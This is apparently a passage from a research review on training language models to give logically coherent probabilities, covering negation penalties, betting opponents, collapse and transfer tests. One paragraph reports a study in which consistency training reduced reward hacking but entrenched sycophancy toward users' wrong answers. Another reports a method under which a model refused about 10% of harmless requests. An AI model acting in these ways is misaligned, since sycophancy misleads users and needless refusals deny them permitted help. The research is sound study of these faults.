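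Calanzone and colleagues trained with only two of the four pairs of answer words, probably "true/false" and "yes/no", so the other two also test whether consistency carries over to new wordings. The model trained only on negation was consistent in 92% and 100% of cases with the trained words. With "correct/incorrect" its consistency fell from 45% before training to 1%, and with "right/wrong" it was never consistent. Training on both rules gave more even results, between 76% and 91% in all four formats. Training on negation alone seems to have taught the model a habit tied to particular answer words rather than the more general behavior it learned from both rules.

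A program can enforce negation without any of these side effects. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, ask the model only about the positive statement and set P(not A) to 1 − P(A). This changes only the output and involves no training. It raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 43% to 72% on a set of inference problems containing negations. The difficult part is working out which part of a sentence the "not" applies to. In "a man with blue shoes was not sleeping", for example, it applies to the sleeping but not to the shoes. On another set of problems, given correct answers for the positive statements, the method was right 94% of the time when it took this into account and 85% when it negated the whole sentence.

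### Transfer to new subjects

Calanzone and colleagues also tested the trained Llama models on 302 science arguments from EntailmentBank. A typical argument goes from "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" through several steps to the conclusion that the ice keeps its mass. They counted how often a model accepted all the premises of a step but rejected its conclusion.

The model trained on implication was consistent on 98% of the steps, regardless of the argument's length, while the untrained model's score fell from 87% on the shortest arguments to 63% on the longest. This gap is weak evidence that the training transferred to a new subject, because every statement in the test is true and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. With yes/no answers, the trained model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none, and its other 78 answers were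 invalid. With true/false answers, it did reject 194 statements and still scored about 97%, but a fair test would also need false statements.

The model trained on both rules, which was the most consistent on BeliefBank, scored about 69% at every argument length, which is better than the untrained model on long arguments and worse on short ones. These results therefore don't show that training on animals and plants makes a model more consistent about physics. There is better evidence that Kim and colleagues' drift loss transfers across subjects, although that loss also covers only one rule.

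### Agreement between wordings

Some newer work trains a model to answer the same way however someone words the question. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to a prompt and to any equivalent prompt. This definition covers only the paraphrase family. A model that gave 0.7 to every wording of A and of "not A" would count as coherent, although the two credences sum to 1.4.

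Their method projects the original model onto the set of models that agree across rewordings. The main theorem states that the result is closer to the ideal model than the original was, provided that the ideal model also agrees across rewordings. The argument is the one behind the accuracy-dominance theorem, applied to whole distributions of answers. It adds a weight for how often people use each wording. If people use one wording with frequency λ and the other with frequency 1 − λ, the guaranteed reduction in average squared distance is

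λ(1 − λ) × |p − q|²

where p and q are the original distributions for the two wordings. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to the other. The "yes" and "no" probabilities each differ by 0.3, so |p − q|² is 0.18. If both wordings are equally common, the model moves to 0.55 on both and gains at least 0.045. If the first is nine times as common, it moves to 0.67 and gains at least 0.016. As before, only the average is sure to improve: if the right answer was 0.4, people who use the rarer wording now get 0.67 instead.

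The theorem assumes that the set of available models is convex, meaning that mixing the answers of any two models in the set gives another model in the set. The set of models that one neural network can represent isn't generally convex, so ordinary training may not reach the projection. In the basic theorem, the projection also adjusts the answers to every prompt people might use, so the theorem alone can't show that training on some prompts will make a model give consistent answers across rewordings of others.

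*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) turned the idea into a training method that doesn't need an answer key. The model attempts a maths problem and a paraphrase of it several times each. The most common final answer across all the attempts becomes the target, and every attempt that reaches it earns a reward of 1. Suppose the model attempts each version eight times and answers 12 six times on the original and three times on the paraphrase, and 15 the rest of the time. Then 12 is the target, with nine answers to seven, and training makes it more likely on both versions. The model could earn full reward by answering 12 to every problem, but a penalty for departing from the starting model discourages this.

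On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 66.2% to 69.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 73.7% to 81.5% for Phi-3-mini. The gains on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, were smaller and less consistent. A variant that rewards each answer for being similar to the others, without choosing a single winning answer, did better on TriviaQA.

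These gains are useful, but the majority-vote reward moves the model away from coherent uncertainty. In the example, nine of the sixteen attempts favoured 12, which might fairly reflect the evidence, and the reward pushes that share towards 100%. Mohri and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a maths problem has one right answer and they want the model to settle on it. For forecasts, the same reward would turn a 56% chance into near certainty. The reported gains are also only in accuracy, so they don't show whether the trained models satisfy any consistency rule other than agreement.

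### Agreement between stated rules and behaviour

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model's descriptions of itself to match what it does. In one session the model describes how it handles some class of requests, and in another it responds to a particular request of that class. A score φ measures how well the description predicts the response, and reinforcement learning maximises the average score:

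loss = −E[φ(description, response)]

The trainer can adjust the descriptions to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the descriptions, or both.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For 50 coins it also learned to state that chance, while for the other 50 it saw only sequences of flips. Pres and colleagues then used 40 of the flips-only coins for consistency training and kept ten for testing. They scored each stated chance by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the model's own flips. For a sequence with seven heads in ten flips, a stated chance of 0.7 scores highest. They adjusted only the statements, so the model could not raise its score by always flipping heads, which would make its coins easy to describe.

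On the ten held-out coins, R² between the chance of heads the model stated and the frequency of heads in its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had seen the true chances of the 40 training coins reached 0.62, so training for agreement worked as well here as training on correct labels.

Of these newer methods, this one comes closest to training credences, because it makes two ways of reading one probability agree, much like closing a cross-format gap. The training transfers to new instances of the trained pattern, but Pres and colleagues didn't test whether the model's stated probabilities satisfied any rule connecting different events, such as one relating the chance that two coins both land heads to the chance that each does.

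The second experiment concerns refusals. For a certain kind of request, the model writes two or three sentences on what it won't write, what it will, and under which conditions. A panel of language models with different ethical outlooks then judges whether its responses comply. Training used 756 examples from eight categories of request. Agreement also improved on two categories left out of training, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, though the task and the form of the question stayed the same.

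For a stricter test, another model, Gemini, read the stated rules and wrote new requests that the first model should refuse or accept under them. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After training on the descriptions, it refused 92% of them and still accepted 99% of those it should have accepted. Adjusting the behaviour instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 15% to 0.5%, but the model also refused about 10% of harmless requests, and its descriptions predicted its behaviour less well.

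Trivial solutions were a constant problem. A model that claims to refuse everything and does so is perfectly consistent. Models also tended to settle on the principle "be safe", which is so open to interpretation that almost any response fits it. Pres and colleagues countered these solutions with the structured question, the varied panel, a penalty for refusals that the stated rule didn't require, and continued training on ordinary instructions.

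The choice of training requests also mattered. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that a vague rule scored as well as a precise one, because there were hardly any refusals to explain. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests on both sides of each rule's boundary. They don't expect the method to make a model consistent in every domain, and they warn that it may miss behaviour too rare to appear in the training samples.

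## Training against an opponent that bets on inconsistencies

A fixed list of rules catches only the contradictions its author thought of. Another approach is to train a model against an opponent that looks for bets it is certain to win at the model's stated probabilities, and to penalise the model by the amount the opponent wins. Andrews proposed a penalty of this kind but didn't test it. Dragonevskiy tested one on small open-weight models, and those experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether the effect of consistency training extends to untrained questions.

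### The objective

The loss has three parts:

loss = task loss + λ × guaranteed profit + μ × (c − t)²

The task loss rewards correct yes/no answers to factual questions. The penalty, weighted by λ, is the guaranteed profit, meaning the arbitrage profit at fixed prices. The anchor, weighted by μ, is the Brier score of a credence c in a statement whose truth value t is known.

In the training runs, the opponent can place two kinds of bet. A negation bet earns |c(A) + c(not A) − 1|/2, as described earlier. A cross-format bet exploits differences between the model's answers when the same question is asked in two formats. Suppose a model assigns a statement a probability of 0.8 when asked for "yes" or "no" in Russian, and 0.5 when asked for "true" or "false" in English. The opponent sells half a unit at 0.8 and buys half a unit at 0.5. The payouts cancel whether or not the statement is true, leaving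 a profit of 0.15, which is half the cross-format gap.

With only these two kinds of bet, a formula gives the best one, so the opponent doesn't have to search. All but one of the training experiments used this formula. They therefore penalised violations of two fixed rules, much like the methods in the previous section, except that they applied the penalty directly to probabilities and included a rule linking two formats. The remaining experiment used an opponent that had to learn where to bet.

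### Measuring the models before training

Dragonevskiy first checked whether current models were incoherent enough to make the training worthwhile, and decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model. The test used 600 groups of related statements about capitals, mountains, rivers, people's ages and balls in boxes, some real and some invented. The main patterns were negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity (if X is longer than Y and Y is longer than Z, then X is longer than Z).

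| Profit per unit staked | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All main patterns, median | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Negation in Russian (yes/no), median | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Negation in English (true/false), median | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| One statement in both formats, mean | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

Every model fell below the threshold. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for the overall median, but also examined the patterns separately and found large violations in some of them.

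The overall median was low because most of the patterns are easy to satisfy without understanding the statements. A model that gave a credence of 1 to everything would agree with itself on paraphrases, keep its credence in "A and B" within the limits, and never accept two comparisons while rejecting the one that follows from them. It would fail only on negation, where its two credences would sum to 2 and the opponent would earn 0.5, the highest profit possible. If a quarter of the groups were negation pairs, the opponent's median profit would still be zero. The smallest model came close to this failure on Russian negations. The opponent's profit there was 0.472, which means that the credences in a statement and its negation summed to about 1.94 or 0.06, so the model was answering almost as if "not" were absent.

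The test also included arguments of the form "A; if A then B; therefore B", where median profits ranged from 0.345 to 0.500. These profits probably reflect the meaning of "if" more than incoherence in the models. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. A profit near 0.5 requires a model to give such a conditional a low probability while also giving A a low probability or B a high one. Many people would likewise reject both "the Rhine is longer than the Nile" and "if the Rhine is longer than the Nile, Paris is in Spain". Dragonevskiy therefore left this pattern out of the main measure.

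Violations were concentrated in particular subjects. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit on negations and paraphrases was zero for capitals and ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. Dragonevskiy suggests that the model contradicts itself where it doesn't know the facts. A third answer format, in which the model chose a numbered option, was unusable because its answers barely correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped when an irrelevant sentence came first.

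The remaining two formats differ in language as well as in answer words. A cross-format gap could therefore come from the model having learned a fact better in one language, a bias towards the word "yes", or both, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

### The first experiment and its collapsed runs

The first training experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model with the largest violations. Dragonevskiy trained it for 1,000 steps, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Four runs with different random seeds used the task loss and the penalty, with λ = 1 and no anchor. Four control runs saw the same questions but used only the task loss.

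| | Untrained | Task loss only | Task loss and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation profit, median | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Cross-format profit, mean | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.862 | 0.789 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 0.720 | 0.950 | 0.704 |

The penalty nearly eliminated negation violations on statements outside the training data, but accuracy was lower than in the control runs, especially on questions that give several comparisons and ask what follows from them.

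The runs behind these averages differed widely. One worked as intended, with a negation profit of 0.006 and correct answers to 85.5% of the factual questions and 97.5% of the chain questions. Two others collapsed, meaning that each model's credences were consistent with one another but no longer tracked the truth. Their accuracy on chain questions was no better than guessing.

Collapse took two forms. In one, every credence moved to 0.5. This is the expected result of training a model that ignores "not" on the penalty alone. If the model gives 0.9 to both A and "not A", the penalty pushes both down equally until they reach 0.5. To reach 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the model would have to learn that the two statements have opposite truth values and which one is true, but the penalty gives no information about which one is true.

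In the other form, credences became extreme and mutually consistent but were unrelated to the facts. For example, a model might be certain that whichever river comes first alphabetically is longer. It would give 1 to "the Danube is longer than the Nile" and 0 to the negation, in both formats. It would also give 1 to "the Nile is longer than the Rhine" and "the Danube is longer than the Rhine", so it would satisfy transitivity, a rule it wasn't trained on. The model would be coherent on every comparison of rivers, even where its answers were wrong.

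Earlier work on detecting what models know ran into both problems. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, without changing the model, so that the classifier's outputs for a statement and its negation sum to 1. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) explains that a classifier can satisfy this by always answering 0.5, so the method includes a second term that rewards confidence. In experiments from *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), removing the confidence term reduced accuracy more than removing the consistency term, and other ways of blocking the 0.5 solution didn't make up for the missing confidence term.

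But rewarding confidence doesn't prevent the second form of collapse. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features, not only truth, can satisfy the same consistency condition. For example, a classifier can satisfy it by answering according to the alphabetical order of the two rivers in a statement and reversing its answer whenever the statement contains "not".

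Training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can collapse in a similar way. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a simplified version of training on one problem. If training does too little to keep the answers varied, the model almost always settles on the answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong. Encouraging all answers equally can keep a correct minority answer available, but can't make it the majority.

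*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this collapse appears only when training covers many problems. The problems share parameters, so a small change that makes the model more certain on some of them can spread to others and grow. The reward then approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. In a small transformer, removing the direction of change that the problems had in common prevented collapse entirely. It is unknown whether the same mechanism caused the collapses under the betting penalty, but that penalty also acts through parameters that all the answers share.

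### Adding the anchor

In the first experiment, the task loss compared some answers with known truths, but nothing compared the credences that the opponent bet on with the truth. The second experiment added an anchor for those credences. If a statement is true, the anchor pulls the credence in it towards 1 and the credence in its negation towards 0. Dragonevskiy did not anchor statements about invented things, reasoning that a credence near 0.5 is the honest answer for them.

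To see the effect of the anchor, take a true statement A and the weights used in the main runs, λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5. Leaving out the task loss, and adding the anchor for A and "not A" together, gives:

| Credences in A and not A | Penalty | Anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

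The penalty is zero in the last three rows, and only the anchor favours the last row over the other two. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend this kind of combination of penalty and anchor for consistency training in general, to exclude trivial solutions. But the anchor needs an answer key for some questions.

Dragonevskiy ran the anchored version ten times and compared it with ten control runs that used only the task loss. Every 200 steps, a program scored each model on a separate set of questions for accuracy, negation and cross-format consistency. The best version from each run, including the control runs, became the final model.

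| | Untrained | Task loss only | Penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation profit, median | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Cross-format profit, mean | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity profit, mean (untrained rule) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.914 |

In a typical negation pair, the two credences now summed to within 0.003 of 1, compared with a deviation of 0.56 in the control runs. Consistency across formats improved less. The profit is half the gap between the answers in the two formats, so those answers still differed by about 8 percentage points on average, down from 23. Accuracy was about the same as in the control runs; the differences in the last two rows are small compared with the variation between runs.

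The anchor made collapse rarer but didn't prevent it entirely. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion. One missed it with 84% accuracy on chain questions, against a required 85%, and one became clearly worse. The anchor also worked with a stronger penalty. Four runs with λ = 1, the value that had caused collapses in the first experiment, averaged 85% accuracy on facts and 95% on chains. Their cross-format profit was 0.058, so the stronger penalty didn't reduce the gap between formats any further.

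An anchor matters even when collapse isn't a danger, because consistency training can strengthen an existing fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave 108 models deliberate faults and then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), but they generally increased sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem). Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that come and go when the prompt changes and reinforces those that don't. None of the seven methods penalised incoherent probabilities, but a false belief that a model holds under every wording would also survive such a penalty.

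### Separating the anchor from the penalty

The anchored runs added both an anchor and a penalty to the task loss, so the comparison above can't show which of them helped. Dragonevskiy therefore ran another version with the task loss and the anchor but no penalty.

| | Task loss only | Anchor only | Penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation profit, median | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Cross-format profit, mean | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

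For cross-format gaps, all of the improvement came from the penalty. For negation, the anchor alone reduced the profit by a factor of 2.4, and the penalty reduced it by a further factor of about 80. In absolute terms, the anchor accounted for more than half of the reduction (0.164 of 0.28). This makes sense because an anchor that pulls A towards 1 and "not A" towards 0 also trains the model to make the two credences sum to 1.

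The anchor's failure to narrow the cross-format gap is harder to explain. If it scored both formats, it should have pulled the two answers towards the same truth value, and so closer together. Dragonevskiy doesn't explain why it didn't.

The anchor-only runs have no reported results for transitivity, the rule not used in training, so it is unclear whether the improvement on that rule came from betting against the model or from teaching it more facts about the same rivers and mountains. A model that knew every relevant fact with certainty would satisfy transitivity without any consistency training.

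### A second model family

Dragonevskiy repeated the anchored experiment on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, with six full-loss runs and six controls. The median negation profit fell from 0.086 to almost exactly zero, and the cross-format profit fell from 0.125 to 0.061. Accuracy on new facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for the controls, and five of the six runs were stable.

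This model's mean negation profit looks much less impressive than its median, having fallen only from 0.221 to 0.076. Each pair can contribute at most 0.5, so a mean of 0.076 with a median of zero requires at least about one pair in seven to have a noticeable violation. The training evidently fixed most negation pairs completely but left a minority badly wrong.

In the main result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median fell from 0.282 to 0.0015, but the new median could also hide a similar minority of large contradictions. The measurement before training had already shown that a median can hide large violations in part of the data.

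### A larger model

Training was less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B. Over four runs, the median negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero and the cross-format profit from 0.059 to 0.030. But one run collapsed, answering only 51.3% of factual questions correctly, and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. The other two reached about 80% accuracy on facts and almost perfect accuracy on chains.

Training on the task loss alone could also harm consistency at this size. In two of the four control runs, it harmed consistency more than it improved accuracy, so the selection rule chose the model from before the first training step.

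Dragonevskiy then tried two changes to the weights, halving λ to 0.15 or raising μ from 0.5 to 0.8, with two runs each. None of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy was between 76% and 80% on facts and at least 98% on chains. Collapse at 7B may therefore have resulted from reusing weights chosen for a smaller model. But only one run in four collapsed outright with the original weights. If the chance of collapse were one in four whatever the weights, four runs in a row would still avoid it about 32% of the time.

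### Overconfidence that looks like coherence

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had an overall median profit of only 0.0001, but Dragonevskiy later found that this was largely due to overconfidence. The evidence is a measure that is 0 for a credence of 0.5 and 1 for complete certainty:

informativeness = 1 − H(c)/H(0.5)

Here H(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c) is the entropy of the credence c, which is largest at 0.5. Credences of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 have an informativeness of about 0.12, 0.53 and 0.92.

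For the 7B model, informativeness was close to 1 on almost every kind of question. Even its 10th percentile was at least 0.70, which corresponds to a credence above 0.95 or below 0.05. The 3B model was similar, while typical values for the 1.5B model were between 0.3 and 0.7. So part of the larger models' apparent advantage in coherence was only greater certainty. SmolLM3-3B behaved more sensibly, because it was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

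Dragonevskiy attributes the difference to how each model family's developers train their models after the initial next-token training. Other evidence also points to this later training, but across several families. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests. All six became more accurate but less well calibrated. For Qwen3-4B in its usual chat format, accuracy on the MMLU test rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 4 percentage points to 24.

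The overconfidence figures describe Dragonevskiy's models before consistency training. The trained models have accuracy figures but no measure of calibration, and accuracy doesn't show whether a model is overconfident. Suppose a model is right about 85% of statements, close to the result of the anchored runs. If it assigns each answer a confidence of 0.85, its average Brier score is 0.1275. If it is certain every time, the score worsens to 0.15, though its accuracy is the same and its answers could be just as coherent.

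An anchor based on the Brier score should in principle discourage this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier term to a reward for correct answers for this reason. But the anchor works only if the model still gets some training questions wrong. Once the model has memorised the training facts, the anchor rewards it for certainty on all of them, and the model may become just as certain about facts it doesn't know.

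Dragonevskiy argues that the opponent itself can punish one form of overconfidence, where a model is too sure of the conclusion of a long argument. The argument starts from a bound on how much certainty can be lost along a chain of n steps:

1 − c(conclusion) ≤ (1 − c(starting claim)) + n(mε + δ)

Each step uses at most m extra premises, each with a credence of at least 1 − ε, and δ is the largest violation allowed per step. If the starting claim has a credence of 0.95, there are ten steps with one extra premise each, and ε and δ are both 0.01, the right side is 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25, so the credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.75.

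That is a minimum, though, so it doesn't limit overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to the Nile being longer than the Danube and 0.6 to the Danube being longer than the Rhine. Transitivity requires it to give at least 0.2 to the Nile being longer than the Rhine, but 0.95 is also coherent, since the Nile could be longer than the Rhine wherever the Danube ranks. A bettor can be certain of a profit when the credence in a conclusion is too low given its premises, but usually not when it seems too high, and then only the anchor can correct it.

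### An opponent that learns where to bet

In the remaining experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the formula with a small neural network that had to learn which bets were worth making. For each batch, the network divided one unit among eight bets. Four were genuine negation or cross-format bets. The other four were decoys, such as a bet pairing "the Nile is longer than the Danube" with "it is not the case that Mont Blanc is higher than Etna". Two unrelated statements can have any combination of truth values, so no credences in them can guarantee the bettor a profit.

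The opponent received the language model's credences and some surface features, such as whether a statement contained a negation and how many words the two statements shared, but no labels showing which bets were genuine. Training alternated between the language model, which was trained to reduce the opponent's profit, and the opponent, which was trained to increase it. The share of the opponent's stake placed on genuine bets rose from about half at the start to about 75% by the end.

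On the two trained rules, training Qwen2.5-1.5B against this opponent worked about as well as training against the formula. The median negation profit was zero, the cross-format profit was 0.041, and accuracy on facts was 83.6%. But accuracy on chains of comparisons was 73.5%, about the same as for the untrained model and far below the 91.4% with the formula. Dragonevskiy blames this gap on the instability of adversarial training.

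The result shows that an opponent can learn to recognise useful bets from profit alone. It doesn't show that an opponent could find contradictions in ordinary text, because this one chose from ready-made pairs and word overlap was a strong clue to which ones were genuine. In ordinary text, an opponent would first have to work out which statements are related and how. If it made a mistake, it could penalise a model for contradictions that aren't real, for example by treating "less than half" as the negation of "more than half". No experiment has yet tested this.

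### How far the improvement spread

The improvement extended to statements of the trained kinds that weren't in the training data. On these, both negation and cross-format violations were far lower than in the control runs. But the training and test statements shared templates, so this shows only limited generalization.

It also spread, though not perfectly, to the untrained wording of negation, "it is false that". The weights of the main Qwen models had been lost, so Dragonevskiy ran this test on the Phi models. Their median negation profit rose from 0.000008 with the trained wording to 0.0052 with the new one. That is still only about 1/24 of the 0.126 in the control runs, and a typical pair of credences summed to within about 0.01 of 1. In the Qwen runs that used only the anchor, changing the wording made almost no difference (0.118 and 0.128). The penalty seems to have taught the models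 a treatment of negation that is mostly general but depends slightly on the trained phrase.

The most interesting result is that transitivity improved in the anchored experiment, although the penalty never included it. Transitivity connects three statements, whereas the trained rules connect only two, and Dragonevskiy had predicted from the hierarchy of local checks described earlier that training at one level wouldn't improve coherence at the next. In the first experiment, the mean transitivity profit was 0.006 for the runs with the penalty, compared with 0.004 for the untrained model and 0.020 for the control runs. The penalty seemed only to prevent damage from the task loss. In the anchored experiment, the profit fell to 0.0015, below the untrained model's 0.0036, and the improvement over the control runs appeared in all ten runs.

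This contradicts the prediction, but the gain over the untrained model is tiny because that model had little room to improve. By the duality between profit and distance, the average change needed to make three credences coherent fell from 0.36 to 0.15 percentage points.

The improvement also doesn't require the model to have learned anything about transitivity. Suppose that, without a bias towards "yes", its credences in "X is longer than Y", "Y is longer than Z" and "X is longer than Z" would be 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. These are coherent, because the third must be at least 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. If the bias adds 0.1 to each, they become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and the third is now below its minimum of 0.6. The same bias makes the credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Penalising that inconsistency would remove the bias and so repair transitivity as well.

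Conjunction, the other untrained rule, was measured only in the first experiment, which had no anchor. The mean profit was 0.069 with the penalty, 0.070 for the untrained model and 0.118 for the control runs. Dragonevskiy reads this as no transfer, in line with the prediction. But transitivity also ended near the untrained model and below the controls in that experiment. Both comparisons include collapsed runs, and a model that answers 0.5 to everything breaks neither rule. It is unknown whether conjunction would also have improved on the untrained model with an anchor.

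None of the experiments tested new subject matter. Pres and colleagues suggest that training a model on some consistency relations might make it satisfy others, much as training on some instructions teaches it to follow new ones, but they have no experiment to support this.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to today's strongest models. The largest model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and most of its measured errors involved negation or a change of format. The frontier models that Potash tested rarely made errors that simple. Their answers conflicted mainly on questions about hidden causes, which these experiments didn't include.

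## Testing whether coherence has spread

A model trained for consistency usually looks consistent on questions that resemble its training data. To find out whether training also made it consistent on other kinds of questions, researchers need a test designed before training, several comparison models, and caution about what they conclude from a sample of questions.

### Fixing the questions in advance

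Before training starts, the tester should write down the propositions, their exact wordings, the answer formats and the improvement that will count as success. Otherwise the tester can easily keep only the rewordings on which the model happened to do well. Dragonevskiy required negation violations to fall at least threefold and cross-format violations at least twofold, with both drops clearly larger than the variation between training runs. In the first experiment, cross-format violations fell by a factor of 2.2, but the ranges for trained and control runs overlapped, so Dragonevskiy recorded a failure. The dated files with these criteria stayed in Dragonevskiy's own records, but an outside registry would be better because others could confirm that nobody had changed them.

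The tester also has to check the logical relations between questions before any model answers them. Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject pairs in which one question wasn't the negation of the other. Human review is probably safer, but it can still miss errors. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) checked 350 groups by hand, each with a question and four reformulations. One question is whether the ground is wet, and its supposed passive version is whether the ground is "made wet". These aren't quite equivalent, since the ground could have been wet all along.

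The plan should also state which answers the tester will discard. Dragonevskiy dropped groups in which the model assigned less than half of its probability to the valid answer words. This removed 27% of the groups for SmolLM3-3B. Training can change which questions drop out, so the tester should report the share of groups dropped for every model.

### What to hold out

Testing a model on new instances of a pattern it was trained on is a weak test of whether coherence has spread. A stronger test uses query families, vocabularies and answer formats that were all held out of training. For example, a model trained on negations about rivers with yes/no answers could be tested on conjunctions about court cases with numerical probabilities as answers. Changing one of these at a time shows where transfer stops, and changing all three together gives the strictest test.

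The result can depend on which pattern is held out, so it helps to repeat the test with a different one each time. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) did this with a model that explains the output of software-checking tools. Each kind of output had four wording templates. The researchers trained on three and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each had been held out once. The explanations scored 82.4% for soundness, compared with 90.0% when training and testing used the same templates. For two kinds of output, the drop was 11 points.

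*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) tested whether consistency training transfers to logical forms absent from training. It trained Llama 3.1 8B only on implications, then measured how often the model's answers changed between equivalent versions of a problem, such as one rewritten with a double negation. Adding the paper's consistency technique to PPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered this rate from about 31% to 15%. The effect therefore transferred to the new forms, but about half of the inconsistency remained.

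### Comparison models

The tester needs to compare the consistency-trained model with three others: the untrained model, a model trained only on the task, and a model trained on the task with the anchor but no penalty. Comparison with the untrained model shows whether coherence improved. The task-only model shows how much ordinary training changes coherence by itself, and comparison with the task-and-anchor model isolates the effect of the penalty. The tester should train all the trained models on the same questions for the same number of steps and use the same rule to select the final version of each.

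The measured benefit of a consistency technique can depend on the control it is compared with. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, the technique also lowered the inconsistency rate from about 36% to 20% under GRPO, another reinforcement learning method. But ordinary supervised training without the technique reached about 20% too, so the technique showed almost no benefit over that control.

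Each version also needs several training runs. Even ten runs without a collapse are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate of up to 26%.

### What to report beside coherence

A coherence score is hard to interpret without the Brier score and the informativeness measure described in the previous section. Counting how often a model gives each answer also helps. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether a conversation broke any of 57 rules, and then asked about each rule separately. Training Gemma-4-31B to make these verdicts agree lowered the share of new conversations with mismatched verdicts from 70.9% to 37.5%. A model could achieve much of this reduction by always reporting a violation, because that answer matches its separate verdicts whenever at least one of them is a violation.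 A count of the trained model's verdicts showed that it still used "yes", "no" and "unsure". Training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set of rules, but only 3.7% of those on individual rules.

Accuracy and coherence need separate scores. In Gu and Chen's study, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of groups. The second figure depends on accuracy as well as coherence, because a model that gave the same wrong answer to every equivalent version would also fail.

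Results for each query family are more useful than an overall average. When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, its overall score stayed at 86.6%, but its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94% and its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It had begun to answer "cannot be determined" to the "all" and "some" questions. It gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions and was wrong each time.

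The test should include questions whose correct answers are uncertain. Potash kept only items with correct probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because coherence is trivial near 0 and 1.

Finally, the tester should repeat each question, in the same words and in different ones, to separate noise from lasting contradictions. Suppose that a model is coherent on average, but each of its credences varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The sum of its credences in A and not A then differs from 1 by more than 0.02 about 64% of the time. Averaging nine runs reduces this to 16%. A tester who can't repeat the questions should choose a threshold well above the noise.

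### What a sample can establish

If the average violation over the tested groups is e, at most a share e/t of those groups can have a violation greater than t, because a larger share would by itself push the average above e. A median gives no such limit. In Dragonevskiy's anchored Qwen runs, the average cross-format profit was 0.041. A profit of 0.25 corresponds to a gap of 0.5 between two answers to the same question, so at most 0.041/0.25 = 16% of the tested statements can have had a larger gap.

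Extending this limit to untested groups requires an allowance for chance. If violations lie between 0 and 0.5 and the tester draws n groups independently, then at 95% confidence the true average is at most

sample average + 0.5 × √(log 20 / (2n))

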